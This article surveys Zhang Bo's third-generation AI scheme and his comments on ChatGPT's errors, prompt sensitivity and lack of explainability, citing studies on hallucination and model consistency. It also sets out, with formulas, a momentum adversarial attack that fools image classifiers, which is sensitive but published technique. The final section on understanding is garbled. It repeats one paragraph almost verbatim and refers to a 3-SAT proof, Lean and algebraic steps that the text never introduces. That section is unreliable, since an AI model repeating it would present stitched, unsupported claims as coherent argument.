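# Zhang Bo on ChatGPT and large language models since 2023

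## Zhang Bo and his idea of third-generation AI

Zhang Bo (张钹, born 1935) is a Chinese computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing who has worked on artificial intelligence since 1978. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and Zhang has since commented publicly on what such systems achieve, why they make mistakes, whether people can control them and whether they should share human values. He tried ChatGPT himself, but he had formed much of his view before then. In 2020 he and two colleagues argued that AI had gone through two generations, each with half of what intelligence needs, and that a third would have to combine the two.

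### Career

Zhang Bo comes from Fuqing in Fujian province. He graduated from Tsinghua's department of automatic control in 1958 and stayed on to teach, according to the university's official biography, *张钹院士简介*. The reporter Zhang Liqing (2026) writes in *院士学长张钹返校，以AI哲思赋能附中育人新程*, an account of Zhang Bo's return to his old school, that he and his younger brother Zhang Ling took up AI together in 1978, when few people in China thought it promising. Zhang Bo found control engineering too mature and preferred a field full of things nobody could yet explain. While he was a visiting scholar in Illinois from 1980 to 1982, the brothers did their research by airmail, in small handwriting on thin paper to save postage. A letter and its reply took twenty days.

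Their main joint work is quotient space theory, a theory of solving problems at several levels of detail. A program groups the details into coarse classes, solves the coarse version, and then works through only the details the coarse answer leaves open, much as a driver picks the motorways before the side streets. Zhang also worked on neural networks and proposed a new way of constructing them, so he knows both of the traditions he later wanted to combine.

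The Chinese Academy of Sciences elected Zhang a member in 1995. He ran Tsinghua's State Key Laboratory of Intelligent Technology and Systems from 1990 to 1996, according to a biography from the World Robot Conference. He was still dean of the university's Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2020 and is now its honorary director. RealAI, a company that grew out of the institute in 2018, sells AI security products and specialised large models to government bodies, banks and others. It describes its field as third-generation AI (RealAI, 2025), so the term is a commercial label as well as the name of a research programme.

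Zhang Bo and Ya-Qin Zhang are two different Tsinghua professors. Ya-Qin Zhang is founding dean of the separate Institute for AI Industry Research, according to its *Research Team* page.

### The first two generations

Zhang set out the scheme most fully in *迈向第三代人工智能* (Zhang, Zhu and Su, 2020), a review article in Chinese written with Zhu Jun and Su Hang, younger computer scientists at Tsinghua. *Toward the third generation artificial intelligence* (Zhang, Zhu and Su, 2023) is an English version.

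First-generation AI is knowledge-driven. It treats thinking as handling symbols according to rules. People write down what they know, and a program reasons from it. MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, diagnosed blood infections and prescribed antibiotics this way. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, drew its rules from 700,000 games by masters. Masters who played against it also helped tune the 6,000 parameters it used to score positions.

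Zhang and colleagues give this approach more credit than many machine-learning researchers would. Symbols combine like parts of a whole, so a person can follow the reasoning. A system that starts with background knowledge can also learn from few examples and apply what it has learned to another field. But the method works only in orderly settings with complete information, and chess is the easiest kind of game in that respect. People also have to enter most of the knowledge by hand, and Zhang and colleagues compare building a usable store of common sense to the Manhattan Project.

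Second-generation AI is data-driven, and its main tool is deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Nobody writes the rules. Training searches a huge family of functions for the one with the smallest average error on a set of examples:

f* = arg min E[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)]

Here x is an input such as a photograph, y is the correct label, θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the network, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. In theory, f* approaches the true relation between inputs and labels as the number of examples grows. Zhang and colleagues list three conditions for this: the choice of network and penalty must not depend on the data, there must be very many examples, and the examples must be complete and free of noise.

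The results were still impressive. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, the machine error rate fell from about 50% in 2011 to 3.57% in 2015, below the human rate of 5.1%. In 2016 Google's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. A year earlier, the best Go programs had reached only amateur level. These systems worked from pixels, sound waves or the layout of a board, and needed little or no expert knowledge.

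The trouble lies in the third condition. Real measurements are always noisy and incomplete, so the theoretical guarantee never quite applies.

### A mountain that becomes a dog

Zhang and colleagues illustrate how badly this can go wrong with an attack on Inception v3, an image classifier from Google. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), from the same group, developed the method in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, though Zhang was not an author of that paper. The classifier correctly labels a photograph of the Alps with 94.39% confidence. After the attacker adds a pattern of noise too faint for a person to notice, the classifier labels the picture a dog with 99.99% confidence.

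The noise is not random. A classifier has a loss J, a number that grows as its answer gets worse, and calculus gives the gradient of J, which tells the attacker whether brightening or darkening each pixel would make the answer worse. The simplest attack takes one step in the bad direction:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇J)

The attacker fixes ε, the most that any pixel may change, at a value too small for people to notice. A great many pixels move at once, though, and every one of them moves in the direction that hurts. Dong and colleagues split the single step into T smaller ones (ten, in the Alps example) and added momentum, a running total g of past gradients:

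g(t+1) = μ · g(t) + ∇J / ‖∇J‖₁

x(t+1) = x(t) + (ε/T) · sign(g(t+1))

The factor μ sets how much of the earlier direction carries over. Momentum stops the attack from fitting too closely to the quirks of one network, which matters because a real attacker often cannot see inside the target. Images built to fool Inception v3 fooled a different network, Inception v4, 22.8% of the time without momentum and 48.8% with it. Networks trained on such attacks were fooled less often, about 15% of the time or less, but Dong and colleagues found that attacks built against several networks at once could overcome this defense too.

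Zhang and colleagues give two reasons why the classifiers are so fragile. The data is incomplete, and the network learns recurring fragments of images that need not be meaningful parts of anything. They describe one unit in a network called VGG-16 that responds most strongly to a small patch on a bird's head, which the network relies on to recognise birds. When an altered picture of a person, a horse or a beer bottle contains a similar patch, the unit responds again and the network classifies the picture as a bird.

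This was a sound reason in 2020 to call data-driven AI unsafe. The classifier's 99.99% confidence did not mean that it had recognised anything, and Zhang and colleagues add that new attacks soon broke many of the proposed defences. The example is much weaker evidence that adding symbolic knowledge would make AI safer, however, because the article reports no test in which a classifier that combined such knowledge with data withstood the same attack.

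### Combining knowledge and data

First-generation AI used knowledge, algorithms and computing power, and the second generation replaced knowledge with data. Zhang and colleagues want to combine all four, and they describe ways to do this as models of "spaces", the forms in which a system holds information. In a symbolic space, the items are separate labels, such as words, that rules can combine. In a vector space, each item is a list of numbers, so a computer can measure how close two items are or use calculus to adjust them.

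The dual-space model, based on the brain, uses vectors for perception and symbols for reasoning. Linking the two is the hard part. In a first-generation program, the symbol "dog" means something only to the programmer, which philosophers call the symbol grounding problem. Zhang and colleagues want the machine to acquire the meaning itself by learning from images that a dog has legs, a head and a tail, then "raising" those parts into a symbol it can reason with. They think images would not be enough for ideas like eating or sleeping, which a machine would have to learn through reinforcement learning, by acting in an environment and learning from the consequences.

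The single-space model does everything in vectors, because computers process them quickly. A technique called embedding turns words into vectors. A program reads a large body of text and adjusts each word's numbers until words that appear in similar contexts lie close together. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting space "quasi-semantic" because they think it keeps some of a word's meaning but loses much of it. They tried the approach by building a system to answer multiple-choice textbook questions from a diagram and a passage of text, such as how many types of layer lie below the continental crust. They reported that systems for this task did only slightly better than guessing.

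They ended by recommending both routes at once, in a triple-space model that links image features, word vectors and symbols. They acknowledged that too little was known about the brain to be sure of copying it, and that nobody could say how far better algorithms would fix deep learning's weaknesses. The article sets out a research programme with some early experiments, and no finished third-generation AI system existed in 2020.

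The qualities Zhang wants from third-generation AI have shifted a little. The Chinese article asks for AI that is safe, trustworthy, reliable and extensible (able to move to new fields without starting again). When Zhang spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2023, he replaced "extensible" with "controllable", according to Xu (2023) in *大模型与生成式人工智能将带来三大变革*, a report in the newspaper Wenhui. By then ChatGPT could already talk about almost any subject, and Zhang was complaining that its output might not meet the user's requirements, so the change makes sense, though it may only be the wording of one talk.

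### How a language model works

The 2020 article's section on machine translation expresses the probability of a translated sentence as a product with one factor per word. Each factor is the probability of that word given the original sentence and the words already translated. Without the original sentence, this is the basic formula of a large language model.

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. Developers split a vast amount of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network reads a stretch of tokens and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The text shows which token came next, so nobody has to label anything. The loss is high if the network gave that token a low probability, and the training program uses the gradient to adjust the network's numbers slightly to reduce the loss. The attack that makes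 a network mistake a picture of the Alps for a dog also uses the gradient, but to change the picture rather than the network. After an enormous number of repetitions, the network can write by choosing a likely token, adding it to the text and predicting again.

At this stage the model continues text, and it may well follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers that people have written. Next they use human feedback. People compare several answers to the same request and mark the best one, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the model before this step. For mathematics and programming, they can often replace the human judge with an automatic check.

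None of these steps guarantees truth. The first rewards likely text, and human feedback rewards answers that people prefer, sometimes perhaps because they sound confident. Hallucination is fluent output that is false or unsupported. Alignment means making a system's output and behavior match human intentions or values, and human feedback is one method for doing this. Zhang questioned the aim of alignment in 2026.

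In 2020, Zhang Bo and colleagues acknowledged that neural translation had a lower error rate than older methods, but criticized it because nobody could explain its output, it was not robust, and it sometimes made serious mistakes. They wanted to add linguistic knowledge to it. By September 2026, according to Zhang Liqing's report, Zhang Bo was describing large models as themselves a combination of knowledge and data.

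### The record of his views

The main statements, in order of date, are these:

- **September 2020:** the Chinese article on third-generation AI, with an English version in 2023.
- **July 2023:** the talk in Shanghai on ChatGPT and large models, in Xu's report.
- **October 2024:** comments on embodied AI, meaning AI that acts in the physical world through a body such as a robot, in a short notice, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *AI's Next Leap* (2024).
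- **January 2026:** remarks at AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing that Tsinghua held with the AI company Zhipu.
- **September 2026:** the talk and student questions at his old school, in Zhang Liqing's report.

The article is the only text that Zhang prepared for publication, and he wrote it with two co-authors. Xu and Zhang Liqing mix brief quotations with a lot of paraphrase. Such reports are decent evidence that he spoke on a given occasion and took a general position, and the evidence is stronger when separate outlets report the same point. According to the academy's notice, he wants AI to go from "say it" to "do it". Two years later Zhang Liqing quotes him as saying that language models can talk but cannot act, so this is very probably his settled view.

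Paraphrases don't reliably show how strongly Zhang holds a view or what exceptions he allows, and reporters may have left out some of his arguments. Reported dates can also be wrong. Xu writes that Zhang first tried ChatGPT a year before the July 2023 talk, some months before the public could use it. Xu also writes that the system was still in the laboratory, so Zhang may have had early access, or Xu's "year ago" may be approximate.

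Translation also introduces errors. In the English abstract of the 2020 article, the goal is AI that is "safe, trustworthy, reliable, and extensible", but the abstract of the 2023 version omits "trustworthy", so the wording varies even in the authors' own English. Notrice (2024), in *AI Technology Provider RealAI Completes New Round of Strategic Financing*, prints the Chinese name of Zhang Bo's institute next to the English name of Ya-Qin Zhang's. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) draws on a transcript of AGI-Next that a Chinese technology influencer's account released, so a mistake could have entered in transcription or translation.

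## What he found when he used ChatGPT

### The school song

In his July 2023 talk in Shanghai, Zhang described a small test in which he asked ChatGPT for the lyrics of Tsinghua's school song. It gave him invented lyrics as if they were real. He told it that it was wrong and typed in the correct lyrics, but when he asked again several times, it kept making them up. The experience annoyed him, according to Xu.

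Xu dates Zhang's first attempt to some months before ChatGPT's public release. That is not impossible, because OpenAI (2022) wrote in its launch announcement that the model underlying ChatGPT had finished training early in 2022. But the date leaves it unclear which version Zhang was testing.

Zhang nevertheless called ChatGPT a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle tasks across all domains, and said it had two of AGI's features. First, in conversation it had reached the behaviourists' goal of making a machine behave like a person. Second, it was "open-domain, multi-task", which he considered a major breakthrough because each earlier system had done one task in one limited field. He stopped short of calling it AGI because it had achieved all this only in language.

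He then named three faults. ChatGPT inevitably makes errors. Its output depends so heavily on the prompt (what the user types in) that changing the input can produce a completely different result. It also does not detect its own mistakes and is hard to correct. Xu's opening summary describes this last fault differently, using a stock Chinese phrase for someone who knows he is wrong and won't change, but the list is probably the better guide to what Zhang meant. Zhang also thought AI had the most room to develop in these three areas.

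OpenAI had already conceded much of this in its launch announcement. It warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect" answers, and that rephrasing or repeating a question could change the result. It also advertised that ChatGPT could "admit its mistakes", but Zhang's experience differed on this point.

Zhang's single test shows that ChatGPT could invent a text that anyone at Tsinghua could check, and that telling it the right answer did not fix the problem. Other people in China had similar experiences that summer. Chen (2023), in the magazine Xinmin Weekly, reports that the data scientist Shi Yong showed ChatGPT poems of his own, and it attributed them to the Tang poet Wang Zhihuan and to Lu Xun. When the magazine asked ChatGPT for experts in a certain field, it named eight people at eight universities, none of whom existed. These stories don't show how often ChatGPT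 went wrong, because people retell the failures and forget the correct answers.

The failed correction is also harder to interpret than it looks, because Xu does not say whether Zhang stayed in the same chat or opened a new one each time. Using a language model does not change the numbers inside it. A correction is more text in the conversation, which the model reads along with the next question, and a new conversation starts without it. OpenAI began testing a memory that carries information between chats only in February 2024, as it announced in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), and extended it to all of a paying user's past chats in April 2025. OpenAI still tells users that memory does not keep every detail. If Zhang opened a new chat each time, ChatGPT had no access to his correction. If he stayed in the same chat, ChatGPT had the correction and failed to use it, which is a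 worse fault.

### Are errors inevitable?

The best argument that they are, at least for one kind of model, came two years after Zhang's talk. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare writing true statements with the easier job of recognising them. They imagine a test called Is-It-Valid. Half the statements in it come from the training text, which they assume to be free of errors, and half are picked at random from all the plausible falsehoods. Any language model can sit this test. It passes a statement as valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

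err ≥ 2 · err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is how often the model produces a falsehood, err_IIV is how often it fails the test, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the gap between the share of the training text above the 1/|E| threshold and the share of the model's output above it. When falsehoods far outnumber valid statements and the model is well calibrated, the last two terms are small, and the model produces falsehoods at least about twice as often as it fails the test.

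If the model accepts a tenth of all falsehoods as valid, each of them has a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|, so together they make up at least a tenth of what the model writes. If a calibrated model rejects valid statements that make up a tenth of the training text, it also puts about a tenth of its own probability below the threshold. There are too few valid statements below the threshold to account for much of that tenth, so most of it must fall on falsehoods. Each kind of mistake counts for only half of the test score, which is where the 2 comes from.

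A model can't work out a person's birthday from their name, for example, so if its training text never mentions the date, it can only guess among 365 days. To estimate how many such gaps there are, Kalai and colleagues use a method from Alan Turing, who showed that the share of items appearing exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. So if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem lowers this bound by δ plus other corrections, which come to roughly two percentage points with 100 million training examples. Kalai and Santosh Vempala had proved a simpler version, without prompts or the option of declining to answer, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

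This doesn't quite explain the school song. Its words are an arbitrary fact in the same sense, since nobody could deduce them, but they surely appear on more than one web page. ChatGPT may have learned them badly.

The theorem also covers less than Zhang's claim. It applies to a base model, which has been trained only to imitate text, and it requires good calibration, which that training tends to produce. The theorem's assumption of clean data is harmless, since errors in the training text would only lead to more errors in the output. Further training can break the calibration, and Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a program that answers some questions using a database and a calculator, replies "I don't know" to everything else, and never states a falsehood. The bound allows this because the program's output doesn't resemble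 the training text, which makes δ large.

Later theory also shows that generating language does not logically require endless error. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies an idealised setting in which an algorithm must learn to produce valid sentences of an unknown language. For any countable collection of candidate languages, some algorithm eventually stops making errors, though this setting is far removed from a chatbot.

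Kalai and colleagues argue that models still hallucinate after further training largely because of how developers grade them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Under such grading, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than no answer. They propose telling the model in advance that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With t at 0.9, the penalty is nine points, and answering raises the model's expected score only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. If they are right, a good part of the hallucination Zhang called inevitable results from a grading choice that developers could reverse.

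### How often models invent facts

Two years after Zhang's talk, a group at the University of Hong Kong tested 37 Chinese and American models in Chinese. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware AI's Tall Tales*, separated two kinds of failure. A factual hallucination contradicts the real world, and they tested for it with information questions, false claims to spot and questions built on contradictory premises. A "faithful" hallucination (their odd name for unfaithfulness) departs from the user's instructions or from the text supplied. Higher scores are better, and the overall score is roughly the average of the two. HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* gives the full ranking, from which these are a selection:

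| Model | Factual | Faithful | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Thinking) | 72 | 100 | 86 |
| Claude 4 Opus (Thinking) | 73 | 92 | 83 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 57 | 88 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49 | 80 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52 | 68 | 60 |
| Grok 3 | 36 | 84 | 60 |
| Grok 3 (Thinking) | 29 | 76 | 53 |
| Spark 4.0 Ultra | 19 | 64 | 41 |

The models were much better at sticking to a given text than at getting facts right, and inventing song lyrics is an error of the second kind. HKU Business School also concluded that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, hallucinate less, but the table only partly supports this. Claude and Qwen did better with reasoning, while Grok 3 did worse, as did Doubao by one point.

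These models are now old. A newer test, AA-Omniscience, asks hard factual questions in fields such as law, health and software, and lets models decline to answer. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. When Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched it in November 2025, the best models scored barely above zero. By the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 54 on a harder version without the easiest questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026).

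The test also measures hallucination rate, the share of a model's non-correct responses that are wrong answers rather than partial answers or refusals. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of only 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, or around 70% of those it failed to get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%, which, combined with its net score, works out at about 59% right and 5% wrong. Carbon got fewer questions right than Fable but was much more likely to leave one unanswered. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

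A low rate is easy to achieve if usefulness doesn't matter. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier 2026 version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. It is a tiny model that can't have been able to answer many of the questions and must have declined nearly all the others, much like the "I don't know" machine that Kalai and colleagues describe. Carbon is more interesting because it answers most of a hard test correctly and usually declines the rest rather than guessing. Zhang was right that errors would persist, but their number can be changed far more than "inevitable" suggests.

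### Changing the wording

Zhang's complaint about prompts is well supported for individual questions but rather poorly for averages. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded factual and mathematical questions, checked that the meaning had stayed the same, and gave every version to 13 models with random variation switched off. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than about five percentage points, but the answers to up to 23% of questions changed between right and wrong.

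One of the 13 was GPT-3.5, the family from which OpenAI built the original ChatGPT. When questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, were reworded, its grade (correct, incorrect or not attempted) changed on about 40% of them. It got only 9% right in their original form, so many of those changes were probably between incorrect and not attempted. Still, the result is close to what Zhang described.

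Chatbots normally choose their words with some randomness, so a different answer to a new wording might be due to chance. To separate the two effects, Faghih and colleagues asked each question in seven wordings, five times per wording, in a follow-up, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026). Rewording a question changed whether the answer was correct more often than repeating it did in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. For example, when the small model Qwen-3 8B took TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, correctness changed in 6.6% of repeats and 17.2% of comparisons between wordings.

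Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from crude marking, where a program accepts answers in only one exact format, rather than from a flaw in the models. With this marking, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across 12 prompts. When another language model judged the meaning of the answers, the standard deviation fell from 28 percentage points to half a point. Human markers found that 88% of a sample of SimpleQA questions got the same verdict under all 12 prompts.

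The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. Hua and colleagues mostly varied the instructions around a question, while Faghih and colleagues reworded the question itself and also judged open-ended answers by meaning. The 88% is also less reassuring than it sounds, because it comes from GPT-4.1-mini, which gets only about 16% of SimpleQA right in Faghih and colleagues' test, and a model that is wrong every time counts as perfectly consistent. Across all six of Hua and colleagues' benchmarks, the verdict still changed with the prompt on 27% of the sampled questions. So "completely different results" was too strong as a general description, but a user who asks one question in one wording has good reason to worry. Most of these tests used small or older models, and the effect may well differ in size in the best late-2026 systems.

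### Recognising and correcting mistakes

Zhang exposed ChatGPT's mistakes by asking again. This works less well with better models, because they repeat their mistakes more consistently. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) gave models questions from the American law school admission test five times each. Small models gave the same answer all five times on only 35–45% of questions, so disagreement was a useful warning. The leading models did so on about 90% or more, and when they were wrong, they usually chose the same wrong answer every time. Taking a majority vote corrected GPT-5's answer on only 18 of 1,037 practice questions.

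With legal documents too, a system could give the same answer every time and still be wrong. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) asked four systems to make the same judgements twelve times. When all twelve answers agreed, they were correct between 80% and 92% of the time, depending on the system.

Models do contain some information about their own reliability. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a test of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the probabilities it gave to its answers closely matched how often they were right before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterward. The Gemini 4 models must also have some way of telling likely errors from likely successes to achieve their low hallucination rates. Otherwise they would decline as many questions they could answer as ones they couldn't. Developers can now train models to say "I don't know", though Fable's results show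 that some have done this better than others.

Mistakes are easiest to correct when the model can check its own steps. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "two" or "three" in ten attempts. Kalai and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and reliably gave the correct answer, one. Faghih and colleagues had models rephrase the questions for themselves, which partly improved the results. Neither method can supply song lyrics that a model never learned.

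Corrections to facts of that sort have to come from outside. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact ran something like a controlled version of Zhang's test, asking leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers 22 of the questions, which Full Fact's staff graded by hand. Many of the answers were reliable, but a handful were clearly inconsistent, and outdated information was a recurring problem. In a separate trial with false claims circulating online, Full Fact counted 39 major errors in five months. Some chatbots gave the right answer a few days later, often citing Full Fact's articles, while others kept repeating the mistake. The chatbots that later answered correctly had a published correction to draw on, whereas Zhang's correction existed only in his chat window.

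## Why he thinks large models work, and what they lack

### Three advances and one sentence

According to Xu, Zhang also said in his 2023 Shanghai talk that ChatGPT worked because of three advances: word embedding; the transformer, a type of network that relies on a mechanism called attention; and self-supervised learning, in which a network trains by predicting the next word. The sentence "She rowed to the bank" shows what each one contributes.

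Embedding turns each word into a list of numbers. Real models use long lists, but this example uses two numbers, one for how much a word has to do with water and one for how much it has to do with money. Suppose "rowed" is (2, 0), "bank" is (1, 1) because it could be a riverside or a business, and the other three words are (0, 0). In a real network, training sets the numbers, and nobody decides what they stand for.

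An embedding alone gives "bank" the same numbers in every sentence. Attention changes them by mixing in information from the words before it:

a_j = exp(q · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q · k_m / √d)

new vector = Σ_j a_j · v_j

The query q comes from "bank", each word j supplies a key k_j and a value v_j, and d is the length of each of these vectors. The weight a_j is larger when the query and key match well. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses the embeddings themselves as the query, keys and values. "Bank" then scores 2 with "rowed", 2 with itself and 0 with the rest, which gives weights of about 0.37 for each of those two words and 0.09 for each of the others. The new vector for "bank" is about (1.10, 0.37), so its water component is now about three times its money component. A real transformer learns how to make its queries, keys and values, and it repeats the calculation through many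 layers.

The network is trained to predict the next word. If it gives "bank" a probability p after "She rowed to the", and "bank" is the correct word, the loss is −ln p, which is 1.6 when p is 0.2 and 6.9 when p is 0.001. Training adjusts the embeddings and the attention together to reduce this loss. A network that connects rowing with water will do better on this sentence, and on many others about boats, than one that has learned only that a noun often follows "the".

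Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), gives a similar explanation. According to the news site 环球网, he said that language models get meaning from the relations between tokens in context, and learn to understand whole passages by predicting one token after another. But Zhang's list leaves out the human feedback used to train a text predictor to answer questions, so it explains a base model better than it explains ChatGPT.

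### Does text become knowledge?

Zhang concluded from these advances that, after about 70 years of research, machines had begun to handle text as knowledge rather than as data. He therefore thought that reaching AGI would require adding knowledge to data, algorithms and computing power.

The first step is fair in a modest sense. A spam filter that counts suspicious words uses text as data. A language model has learned from a lot of text in which people wrote what they know about rowing, so it can answer that the woman who rowed to the bank was in a boat, although the sentence doesn't mention one.

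But knowledge, as most people use the word, has to be true, and the three advances don't separate true sentences from false ones. The loss on "She rowed to the bank" is the same whether or not she did. The techniques also aren't specific to text. BAAI's models turn images, video and actions into tokens and predict them too, and 环球网 reports that BAAI has extended the approach to brain signals from people, macaques and mice. Few people would say that such a model treats a mouse's brain signals as knowledge, but text is different because people had already put their knowledge into it.

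Zhang had been more critical of word vectors in 2020, when he and his co-authors called them "quasi-semantic" and thought they lost much of a word's meaning. Attention may be part of the reason he changed his mind, since it lets a word's vector depend on the sentence it appears in.

His second step is harder to follow. If ChatGPT already handles text as knowledge, it has the fourth element, and it isn't obvious what is left to add. He may have meant a different kind of knowledge, such as explicit facts and rules that a person can inspect, which is what the 2020 article proposed.

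### Which generation do large models belong to?

The same difficulty came up in September 2026, when Zhang Bo answered students' questions at his old school. He listed the four elements again and said that second-generation AI learned from data as a "black box", while the third generation had to combine knowledge with data and achieve real understanding. Zhang Liqing then reports him saying that large models combine knowledge and data, and are not simply big data. Zhang Liqing does not say whether Zhang Bo counts today's models as third-generation AI.

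Large language models qualify as third-generation AI if combining knowledge with data is enough. Zhang's 2023 talk gives this reading some support, because he contrasted ChatGPT's wide range with the narrowness of both earlier generations.

However, third-generation AI may also require real understanding, in which case large models would have the right components but not yet qualify. This also fits the 2023 talk, in which he said China had yet to develop third-generation AI and insisted that machine learning from big data must give correct results, a standard ChatGPT plainly did not meet.

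Large models could even be placed in the second generation. Zhang describes that generation's learning as a black box, and in 2023 he said that even ChatGPT's developers could not explain where its abilities came from. On this reading, his remark about combining knowledge and data would describe only what the training text contains. A short newspaper summary of a school question session is not enough to show which of these he meant, and he may have been using the labels loosely.

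If large models already are the third generation, developers can mostly keep improving them, but otherwise they have to add something. Deng Zhonghan, a chip designer who leads a Chinese project called Starlight, thinks they should add human knowledge in the form of rules and constraints. He told the reporter Zhang Shoulin (2026), in *中国工程院院士邓中翰：将CPU所承载的规则约束嵌入大模型底层，可减少AI幻觉*, that his team builds these into the computation beneath a large model. Graphics processors handle the statistical prediction and an ordinary processor handles logic, causes and constraints, with the aim of blocking predictions that break the rules. In 2025 the team ran a DeepSeek model on a single chip of this design.

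This is close to what Zhang Bo and his co-authors proposed in 2020. But Deng gave no figures for how much hallucination the method prevents, and he has a chip to promote. A rule can reject an impossible date or a claim that breaks a law of physics, but it is hard to see which rule would have stopped ChatGPT from inventing a school song, since false lyrics can be perfectly good Chinese.

### The golden key

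Zhang's other complaint in 2023 was that AI had no general theory. He argued that every earlier system had worked in one limited field, so there was no general system for such a theory to explain. ChatGPT removed that obstacle, but the same "magic box" produced both astonishing results and nonsense, and nobody could infer the cause from its behaviour. Zhang said that if researchers could work out how generative AI works internally, they would find the "golden key" to its development. He also expected general models to set off a boom in the hardware and software built on them.

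At a security conference in the summer of 2024, Zhang offered a partial explanation of the puzzle. He said that generative AI had three abilities (generating language, conversing in it and transferring what it had learned to new tasks) and that hallucination came with them. He argued that errors were unavoidable because "we require diverse output". *“全球蓝屏”事件发出预警,AI时代网络安全威胁有多大?* (Ma, 2024) also quotes him contrasting these errors with those of ordinary machines, which people can usually control.

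This argument works better if "diverse" means able to write about almost anything. Kalai and colleagues' error-free program, with its database and calculator, avoids falsehood by giving up nearly all of that range. A chatbot also varies its output by choosing among likely words with some randomness, and it sometimes chooses badly, but this doesn't explain all its errors. When Faghih and colleagues switched the randomness off, models still got many questions wrong.

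"Uncontrollable" also covers two separate problems. Developers can control how often a model makes false statements, as the low hallucination rates of the Gemini 4 models show, but they can't reliably predict which answer will be false. A theory of what happens inside the model might help a good deal with that prediction.

Other Chinese engineers have made the same complaint. Ma reports that Wu Jiangxing, who also spoke at the 2024 conference, said it was still unclear how a trained model works, which makes a specific fault hard to locate. In his October 2026 interview with Zhang Shoulin, Deng Zhonghan said that one of the basic problems with language models was still that how they work is unexplained.

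Zhang therefore identified a problem that people in the field still took seriously more than three years later. The evidence is weaker for the idea, which Xu attributes to him, that *only* a thorough understanding of the mechanism would allow further development, since models improved enormously without it.

Zhang also seems to conflate two kinds of theory. A theory of a network's mechanism would explain which internal steps led to an answer. Kalai and colleagues' theorem about hallucination instead holds for any base model that meets its assumptions, regardless of how the model works internally. It is the sort of general result Zhang said AI lacked, although it covers only one kind of behaviour.

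### Understanding, and a program that checks proofs

Zhang's requirement of "real understanding" is hard to test because reports of his views don't include a definition. If it means following an argument, *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* is some evidence that models have it, because the LSAT, the American law school admission test, largely tests reasoning.

By the behaviourist standard that Zhang applied to ChatGPT's conversation in 2023, it is hard to deny that a system with such a score understands arguments. The 2020 article had a different idea of meaning, in which a machine connects the symbol "dog" to the legs, head and tail it has seen, and a test score does not show that a model has made that connection.

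The system could not have copied this from its training text, because most experts believed the opposite. By the behaviourist standard that Zhang applied to ChatGPT's conversation in 2023, it is hard to deny that such a system understands some mathematics. The 2020 article used a different account of meaning, in which a machine connects the symbol "dog" to the legs, head and tail it has seen. A proof about 3-SAT does not show that a model has made such a connection.

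Pairing a model with Lean may support Zhang's case for combining methods, though this is an inference from his scheme, not an argument he is reported to have made. The model learned from data, while Lean applies explicit rules that people wrote, much as first-generation AI did. The model can propose steps that no rule would have suggested, and Lean rejects any that don't follow. Together they can produce results that are certain to be correct, which is what Zhang asked of machine learning in 2023.

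But the inference has limits. Lean checks the proof, though the model has to come up with the idea of writing the numbers as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1. Lean contains rules of logic and a library of mathematics, but not the common sense that Zhang and his co-authors hoped to build in when they wrote the 2020 article. They also wanted to link vectors and symbols within one system, whereas Lean and the model remain separate programs. Someone who thinks data-driven learning is enough could fairly describe Lean as a tool that a large model uses, like a calculator.

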